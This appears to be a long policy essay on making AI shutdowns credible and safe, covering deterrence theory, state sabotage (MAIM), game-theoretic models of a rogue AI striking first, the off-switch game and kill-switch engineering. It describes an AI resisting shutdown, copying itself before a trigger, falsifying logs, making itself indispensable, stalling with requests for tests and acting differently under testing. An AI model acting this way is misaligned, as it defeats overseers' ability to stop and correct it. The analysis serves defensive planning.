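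Another way to make the threat believable is to delegate the decision to someone who minds the blackout less, or to a machine. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The paper also warns that adversaries can manipulate AI systems. A rogue AI could likewise use false data to set off an automatic blackout.

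Schelling suggested a threat that "leaves something to chance". A government that would never knowingly order a blackout might still take smaller steps that could cause one by accident. Disconnecting data centres is a realistic example, since a sudden loss of demand can destabilise a grid.

Suppose each large disconnection has a 5% chance of starting a regional blackout. If the government takes one such step and then backs down, it loses an average of 4.3 points, only 0.3 more than if it backs down at once. The step is worth taking if it has at least an 8% chance of making the company give in. If the company expects six steps, it faces a combined blackout risk of about 26%, enough to make refusing worse than giving in. But if both sides hold out through all six, about one confrontation in four will end in an unintended blackout.

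The simplest way to make the threat believable is to threaten something that would do the government less harm. If it would lose only 2 points by cutting off the company's own building, it would rather do that than lose 4 by backing down. A measure that does the government less harm is also easier to misuse, as governments have shown with internet shutdowns. If a country protects its own people against a blackout, its rivals may suspect that it plans to cause one. Some Cold War strategists similarly opposed missile defences because they feared that a protected country would be more willing to attack.

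### Would a government halt a popular service?

A company has good reason to doubt the threat of a regional blackout, because the blackout would also cut off power to voters. It may not fear one much either, since its data centres could run on diesel for two days.

A threat to halt only the company's own service is easier to believe, because governments have done this to very popular services. India banned the Chinese video app TikTok in June 2020, when it had roughly 200 million users there. The ban came two weeks after a deadly border clash with China, and users could switch to other video apps, so the ban did the government little harm.

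The United States found it harder to act against the same app. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app went offline for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. The government hesitated even though a law upheld by the highest court is about as firm a commitment as a democracy can make.

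The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that the US government will interrupt a leading AI service. But customers could use rival models, and the government reversed the order within four weeks. It would be much harder to halt a model that hospitals and payment systems relied on and couldn't quickly replace.

Large financial firms created the same difficulty in 2008. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on September 15, then rescued the insurer AIG the next day because it feared a wider collapse. Carrying out a threat once doesn't necessarily make the next one more believable, because everyone has seen the damage it does. An AI company that understood this would have a reason to become as hard to replace as possible.

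### Sabotage as deterrence between states

States may also threaten to shut down each other's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would alarm its rivals. It might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have less reason to race.

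They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it might extend to physical strikes on the computers and energy supplies that AI training needs. A country that carried out such strikes would be imposing a drastic shutdown on another.

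*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. This makes Schelling's problem less severe. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying its attacker, but sabotaging a dangerous project may remove the danger. If the sabotage is effective and has few drawbacks for the country doing it, the threat is believable because carrying it out makes sense.

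#### Would sabotage be enough?

Critics doubt that sabotage would be effective enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers could recover from an attack on a training run by going back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises simulating an AI race, the two sides often sabotaged each other and kept going at a slower pace.

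Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion and its government values success at $1 trillion. Even if sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the average return is $200 billion, so the project is still worth starting. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to make it a bad investment. If rivals can't achieve that, they would have to threaten further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers much more dangerous.

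Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can help even if the state continues. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also suggest threatening the riskiest methods most strongly, so that states choose safer ones. This reply is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim than the original proposal, which was that the threat would prevent a race, not just slow it.

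#### Where is the line?

A threat also has to make clear what would trigger it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is the obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human help. MIRI replies that this leaves little time to respond, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

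Rivals would also have to notice that someone had crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A sudden advance could surprise a government that only counted chips and data centres. MIRI adds that the proposal is partly circular, since states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but might need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

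Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. But a vague line may be riskier for AI than for cyberattacks, because AI companies approach the proposed line through their ordinary work, while a country can easily avoid attacking another's power grid.

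#### Would one nuclear power attack another?

The harm to the threatener is still a problem when the target has nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds the basic threat unbelievable and would rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they add that a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

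Whether the threat would be believed depends largely on whether leaders think AI could make nuclear weapons useless. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AI won't allow a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If so, a rival's lead in AI would be less frightening and an attack to stop it less worthwhile. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that beliefs matter more than the facts, since a government might attack because it wrongly feared losing its deterrent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the same danger and warns that a rival might accept the risk of nuclear war to protect its sovereignty.

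Past cases show that states do carry out sabotage, but they are poor evidence that the threat of it makes a major power stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against those of Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

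*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that better chips and algorithms would probably make deterrence by sabotage temporary. The paper also points out that such deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that hadn't understood the threat might continue its project and then mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

Some American proposals from 2026 would work against MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to promise specific responses, such as economic sanctions, to anyone who attacks its AI infrastructure or steals its models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI systems more resilient so that attacks achieve less. MAIM depends on each side being able to sabotage the other, so Hendrycks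 and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation. The United States can't fully follow both sets of advice, and a rival that saw it trying might not know which threat to believe.

### Threats to reverse geoengineering

The debate over solar geoengineering offers a partial parallel. A state that opposed another's cooling programme could threaten to release a warming agent, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, or to try to remove or weaken the reflective particles. Parker, Horton and Keith discuss both forms of counter-geoengineering in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018).

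How believable the threat is would depend on why the state objects. A cold country that wants a warmer climate would lose little by cancelling the cooling, so others should take its threat seriously. A hot country that objects only because nobody consulted it would harm its own people by doing the same, much as a government does when it orders a blackout.

As with MAIM, a state using counter-geoengineering would undo what it objects to, not just punish someone for it. But rival states could keep adjusting the temperature in opposite directions for years, while successful sabotage might stop an AI project for a long time. Nobody has built a counter-geoengineering system, so for now states lack the means as well as the will to carry out the threat. In the Bologna experiment, the power to cancel other players' decisions left the groups worse off.

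### Can a threat deter an AI?

Deterring someone is easier if you know what they want. People fear prison because they value their freedom, but a rogue AI's values may be unknown. If it wanted only to finish one task, the threat of a shutdown might make it hurry. If it had copies elsewhere, losing one data centre might not matter to it. And a threat can't deter an accidental spiral, because none of the systems involved is planning it.

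Shutdown may still be one of the few threats that would matter to an AI with unknown aims. An AI can achieve most goals more easily if it is running, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But for the same reason, the AI would have a motive to prevent the shutdown. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models had resisted shutdown in tests.

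Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threats won't deter a capable AI whose goals differ from ours, because it already expects the worst, which is that people will switch it off. A company has no reason to keep running a system that pursues the wrong goals if it can replace it with a better one, and the law lets the company delete its own software. Criminologists have long noticed that a robber who already faces execution likewise has nothing more to lose by killing the witnesses.

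Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to show why such an AI might strike first. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

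Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory of two sides whose sensible choices leave them both worse off.

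The result depends on the assumed payoffs, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent is so costly that it earns 2,500 instead of 5,000. Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but each still wants to attack if it expects an attack. If q is the chance that people will attack, the AI should attack when

1,000q + 2,500(1 − q) > 3,000(1 − q)

which is true when q is above one third. A public threat of shutdown could therefore provoke an AI that would otherwise have left people alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, peace can't be stable if the AI has anything to gain from a confrontation, because people foresee the betrayal and try to shut the AI down first.

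Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that people and an AI might each have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. But this applies only to an AI with some chance of winning, because a weak system that attacked would lose. Salib and Goldstein describe the systems available when they wrote as too weak for real strategic competition, and OpenAI was able to stop its own agents in July 2026 without a fight.

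### Promising not to shut it down

Schelling observed that a threat works only if it comes with a promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" means little unless the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. People who want to deter an AI would have to convince it that they will leave it running if it behaves.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could make such a promise believable, even by giving AI systems a legal right not to be switched off. As AI became more powerful, people would have more reason to break it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then trade its work for computing power, and each side would lose the benefits of future trade if it attacked the other.

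In their table, trade would have to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000. Even then, each side would want to attack if it was sure the other would. The proposal also assumes that people will have something to sell to an AI that may be better than they are at most work. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true for a long time, because an AI might still gain by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on what it does best.

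*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI systems could have rights and still be shut down legally, as long as people followed a fair procedure. An AI may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete it whenever they like. An emergency may leave no time for a hearing, but people could stop the AI first, keep a copy and decide afterwards whether to run it again. An AI that believed a promise that the stop was temporary would have less to lose by accepting it than one that expected deletion.

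### An AI that wants an off switch

It would be safer to build an AI that doesn't need deterring. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would choose to let a person switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan and three options: carry out the plan at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to approve it or press the switch.

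Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of gaining the person 100 points and a 30% chance of losing them 100. Acting at once is worth 40 points on average (70 − 30), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the plan is good, waiting and letting the person decide is worth 70 on average, because they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the person decides rationally and the robot thinks its plan could turn out either way.

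The result is weaker if the person makes mistakes or the robot is very confident:

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 99% | 98 | 99 | 89 |

If the robot is 99% confident, it would rather bypass a person who errs 10% of the time. When gains and losses are equal, as they are here, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

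Officials who order emergency shutdowns in a hurry and on poor evidence will make many mistakes, so even an AI that wanted the best for people might have a reason to resist being shut down. More accurate alarms would prevent unnecessary blackouts and help keep a well-meaning AI cooperative.

The game assumes that the robot is trying to help, so it doesn't show that a rogue AI would accept a shutdown. An AI with its own aims doesn't treat an attempt to switch it off as useful advice. The result is best understood as a goal for designers, who would have to make an AI uncertain about what people want and keep it uncertain as it became more capable.

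### Too useful to switch off

A threat of shutdown can also become less believable over time as people come to rely on the AI. Suppose leaving a dangerous system running would do a country 4 points of harm. Switching it off in the first year would do 1 point of harm, and each year of delay would add another point as more people depended on it. The government would be willing to switch it off during the first three years. By the fifth year it would prefer to leave the system running, even though nobody had decided to give up the option of shutdown.

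Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems could become indispensable in this way. This can happen without an AI planning it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, and so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until early 2026. GPT-4o wasn't dangerous and a replacement was already running, so retiring it should have been a much easier decision than switching off a system that hospitals needed.

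A capable AI might also deliberately encourage people to depend on it. It could offer excellent service at a low price, or take on work that nobody else understood. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI might persuade people to leave it running. It might also gain leverage over them by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information.

Officials would probably hesitate even without such pressure, because the harm from a shutdown would be immediate and certain, while the harm from the AI might still be only a prediction. A delay might be enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, even if it never convinced them that it was safe. To gain time, it could ask for one more test or point out which patients would die if it were shut down.

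Usefulness protects an AI only while people can't get the same service elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein expect a company to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals as soon as it can get one that shares 80%. A government could make its threat more believable by ensuring that essential services had a tested replacement, ideally one that didn't run the same model. The AI's owner would then know that the government had less to lose by switching the AI off.

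## How could a shutdown be made to do less harm?

A shutdown would do less harm if officials could stop only the machines involved, and if hospitals, waterworks and banks could keep working without them. Factories have used emergency shutdown systems for decades, and some of their methods would suit AI. But these preparations cost money even if nobody needs them, and an attacker could exploit several of them.

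### How a chemical plant stops itself

Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which stop a process when it becomes dangerous. Feldgoise and colleagues cite them as an established kind of kill switch. Sensors measure something simple, such as the pressure in a tank, and a small dedicated computer closes valves or stops pumps if the reading goes above a fixed limit. This equipment is usually separate from the computers that run the plant from day to day, so a single fault is unlikely to disable both.

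Many industrial plants use three sensors and shut down when at least two detect a problem. One broken sensor then can't stop the plant by mistake or keep it running in an emergency. Engineers also like valves that need power to stay open, because a spring closes them if the power fails.

A plant can remain dangerous after everything is switched off. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps, and three reactors melted down.

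Safety equipment may sit unused for years, so engineers test it regularly to find hidden faults. If such faults appear at random at a rate of λ a year, and the tests are T years apart, the average chance that the equipment won't work when needed is roughly

λT / 2

For example, a valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) has about a 1% chance of failing in an emergency if engineers test it every year, and about a 5% chance if they test it every five years.

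Tests only help if somebody acts on the results. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency button, which drove control rods into the reactor to stop the reaction. The rods had graphite tips, which briefly sped up the reaction and helped to destroy the reactor. Engineers had seen this effect in tests at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

### What carries over to AI

An AI kill switch also needs to be independent, because it offers little protection if it runs on computers that the AI can reach. Gruetzemacher recommends that any automatic cut-off be designed to disconnect the AI by default if the cut-off itself is compromised.

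Testing carries over less well to AI. The formula assumes that faults appear at random, but a capable AI might stop when told to in every test and resist only in a real emergency. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. An electrical breaker works the same way whether or not the AI cooperates, so a successful test of the breaker is much better evidence that a shutdown will work than a successful test of the model's obedience.

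Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a tank will burst, but nobody knows what reading would prove that an AI is out of control. Gruetzemacher would therefore use automatic cut-offs mainly for an AI that spirals out of control by accident. Against an adversarial AI, people would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had checked that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for a widespread blackout, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

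A clear limit can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. The rule closed the market early on two days in its first week, partly because investors rushed to sell before prices reached the limit, and regulators then suspended the rule. An AI that knew what would trigger a shutdown might also rush to copy itself before reaching that point.

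### Choosing the right switch

Feldgoise and colleagues, who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divide kill switches into levels, from the chips and buildings an AI needs to the software and networks it acts through. The table gives examples, and those in the first row come from Axios's description of Agent Kill Switch, a product of the software company Salesforce.

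| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who could probably do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Halt one request, session or agent | Suspend a whole company's account | The firm that runs the agent |
| Access to the model | Block one user | Withdraw the model from everyone | The developer or cloud provider |
| Network | Block one address for a while | Cut the links between many addresses | A network company |
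| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data centre's operator |

The best measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict the criminal's access without affecting other users. Blocking a network address is also narrow, but the criminal may soon find another. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues think officials may need several broader measures at once, which takes more coordination.

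The white paper's example of an agent on leased hardware is a good test of the four proposed questions for officials, which cover source, disruption, control and checking. The source is a few racks in a shared building. The least disruptive measure is probably to disconnect those racks from the network, which the building's operator can do even if the firm renting them won't. Officials shouldn't rely on the firm's logs to check the result, because the agent has falsified them, but they could ask the network carriers whether traffic from the racks has stopped.

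Agent Kill Switch works partly by blocking the credentials an agent needs. Salesforce says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for agents inside a company's own systems, but the switch wouldn't cancel passwords that an agent had stolen elsewhere.

### What RAND recommends

Two RAND studies deal with different parts of the problem. Somani and colleagues want governments and companies to notice a loss of control earlier and respond faster. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, better tests for warning signs, tracking of computing resources, and protection for employees who report dangers. They also say companies should have clear rules for when to raise an alarm, and fast, flexible ways to contain an AI.

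Their evidence includes signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models, and the lack of agreed alarm thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. This is good evidence of gaps in preparation, but it doesn't show which containment measures would work. The July 2026 incident supports at least the advice about alarms, since OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an alarm in June.

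Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, assumes that some accidents will happen anyway. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct a mistake. Jackson wants companies and governments to limit how far an AI failure can spread and to keep essential services running without AI.

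Jackson also argues that this would be worth the expense. In one illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later but suffers 5% less damage from accidents eventually overtakes the leader. The 5% is an assumption, and the wider argument rests on hypothetical futures, crisis exercises, and comparisons with civil defence and counter-terrorism. This is a reasonable case for planning, but a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend. Jackson warns that a company may not bother to protect itself if a failure at another, careless company could still spread to it.

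### Finding the machines

Emergency services can respond faster if they already know where the large computing sites are, who runs them and whom to call at night. A useful starting point is the proposal in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) to use computing capacity to decide which data centres need oversight. Jackson compares this with knowing which local factories hold dangerous chemicals. American law has required many such factories to report their stocks to local emergency planners since 1986.

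A register is one of the cheaper preparations, though companies would have to keep it up to date and might object to revealing their customers. A saboteur or hostile state could also use it as a list of targets. Giving each local authority only its own part of the list would reduce that danger but slow a nationwide search for an AI.

Knowing where the buildings are doesn't reveal which agents are running inside them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, quoted by McEachran, said agents were loose in American networks and "nobody can see them or verify who built them". The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would have the US standards institute develop guidance on controlling agents.

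### Switches that an attacker could use

Backup power can keep a data centre running for days after grid power is cut, so an effective power switch has to disconnect the batteries and generators too. Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button that does this, mainly to protect firefighters. Gruetzemacher wants large power stations and grids to have a similar physical shutdown, under human control, that a cyberattack alone can't bypass.

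A sudden power cut can corrupt data, and it erases the computers' working memory, which investigators may need. People also press emergency power-off buttons by accident. If that happened once every 50 years at each of 200 sites, there would be about four accidental shutdowns a year. Each would affect only one site, so customers with a second site could switch to it.

A remote switch would let officials act when nobody at the site would help, but it would create a larger danger. If one system controlled all 200 sites, a single mistake or break-in could stop them all. A button pressed in person at each site is slower but much harder to misuse on that scale.

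In 2017, hackers put malicious software on the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They might have been able to disable the plant's protection, but they were discovered after they apparently made an error that caused the controllers to shut the plant down. The controllers had a physical key that could block such changes, but staff had left it in the wrong position.

Some proposals would build the switch into the chip. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would need a valid licence to run. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar idea, in which a regulator would periodically renew the licence and could withdraw it. According to the article, such chips would be a tempting target for hackers, and repressive governments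 might misuse them.

A shorter licence would stop a rogue AI sooner but leave less time to fix a fault at the regulator. If a licence lasts 30 days, a rogue AI might keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator stops renewing the licence. If it lasts an hour, a fault at the regulator could stop every licensed chip within the hour, including those that hospitals use. An attacker could also stop the chips by blocking renewals until the licences expire, without having to break the encryption.

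Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, adds that these features could be expensive for American chipmakers, and that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government might shut down their computers. Foreign customers have had more reason to worry since the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. CNAS (2024) recommended public funding for research into the security of such hardware. It seems right to do this research first, because a flaw in a chip is hard to correct once millions are in use.

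### Stopping one customer

A data centre may run programs for many customers at once, and Jackson points out that this makes one customer's misbehaving AI hard to find. Unless the operator has prepared, finding the right machines could take longer than the emergency allows. Jackson recommends tools for isolating one customer and ways for customers to tell each other about unusual activity.

Tools that isolate a single customer would greatly reduce collateral harm. If a building has 50 customers, isolating one leaves 49 running. However, the operator has to keep an accurate record of which machines each customer uses. An intruder who took over the tools could also disconnect a hospital and leave the rogue agent running.

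Engineers can also permanently divide a data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design with strictly separated sections and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It recommends such sites for uses like national security and emergency response. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most businesses. Flaws in fixed software are also harder to repair.

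A power company that can disconnect its control systems from the internet can keep supplying electricity during an internet shutdown. But the company has to test this beforehand, because some forgotten program may need an outside connection. A government that can disconnect its country's network from the global internet can also use that ability for censorship, as Iran's has.

### Keeping services going without AI

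In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and people still knew how to use them.

Jackson recommends keeping this kind of fallback wherever AI runs essential services. The fallback could be an older program, paper records or manual controls. It may be slower and less efficient, and staff have to practise with it. The aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched some of its plants to manual operation after a cyberattack in 2019, and the attack still cost it roughly $70 million. Old software is also a security risk if nobody keeps fixing its flaws.

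Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and electricity, and notes that losing natural gas in winter could be especially dangerous in cold places. Extra stocks would also help in a storm or a war, so a government could justify buying them without being sure about the danger from AI. They still cost money to store, and medicines expire.

Gruetzemacher adds that leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew the country could survive it. That confidence could also make them too willing. In the earlier break-even example, a blackout that would kill 10,000 people was worthwhile if the chance of a real threat was above 1%. If better preparation reduced the deaths to 2,000, a chance above 0.2% would be enough. But officials who always acted at that lower chance would order 500 blackouts for every real emergency instead of 100, killing a million people either way.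 Preparation saves the most lives if officials still demand good evidence.

### Communicating without the internet

People responding to an AI emergency would need to talk to each other even if the internet and phone networks were down. Smith and colleagues found that officials in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted secure communications they could use during a large cyberattack. Satellite phones might work, and so might shortwave radio, which can reach hundreds of miles without cables or satellites but carries little data and takes some training.

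An AI could imitate a minister's voice on any of these systems. Officials could guard against this with code words exchanged in person and kept on paper. They would have to replace the codes regularly, because a stolen list would make a false order sound genuine.

### Restarting carefully

Gruetzemacher suggests that computers should restart in a "safe mode" that lets engineers check them before normal work resumes. AI data centres might need a purpose-built version. Restarting a power system after an emergency shutdown would require two people to prove their identities physically, so that an AI couldn't turn the power back on with a stolen password.

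This protection would slow recovery if one of the two people couldn't get there. If each has a 90% chance of arriving in time, both will do so only 81% of the time. If any two of three authorised people are enough, the chance of having enough people rises to about 97%. A third person also gives an attacker one more target to bribe or deceive, but the attacker would still need two.

### Practising

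Exercises can reveal some gaps before a real emergency. In the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but had to start from the government's general list of critical sectors. They also suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other machines. In two of the four runs, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights.

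For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-funded AI model for cyberattacks. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second half, a similar model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost the influence it had had over the first developer.

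These exercises show what experienced officials think they lack, but nobody had to disconnect a real machine. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, though this doesn't show that anyone has practised responding to an AI incident.

Companies can test real shutdowns on a small scale. For years, Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off some of its servers at random during working hours, to make sure its service can keep running without them. A hospital could similarly turn off one AI tool for an afternoon, with extra staff on hand. Such tests take working time and can cause the failures they are meant to reveal, so it makes sense to start with services that nobody's life depends on.

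Drills also reveal the plan to anyone watching, possibly including an AI with access to staff email. Organisers can keep the details on paper and vary them, but with too much secrecy, the people who need the plan couldn't follow it. At a minimum, the staff on call should practise deciding to stop a system when the evidence is unclear, and know that they won't be punished for a reasonable false alarm.
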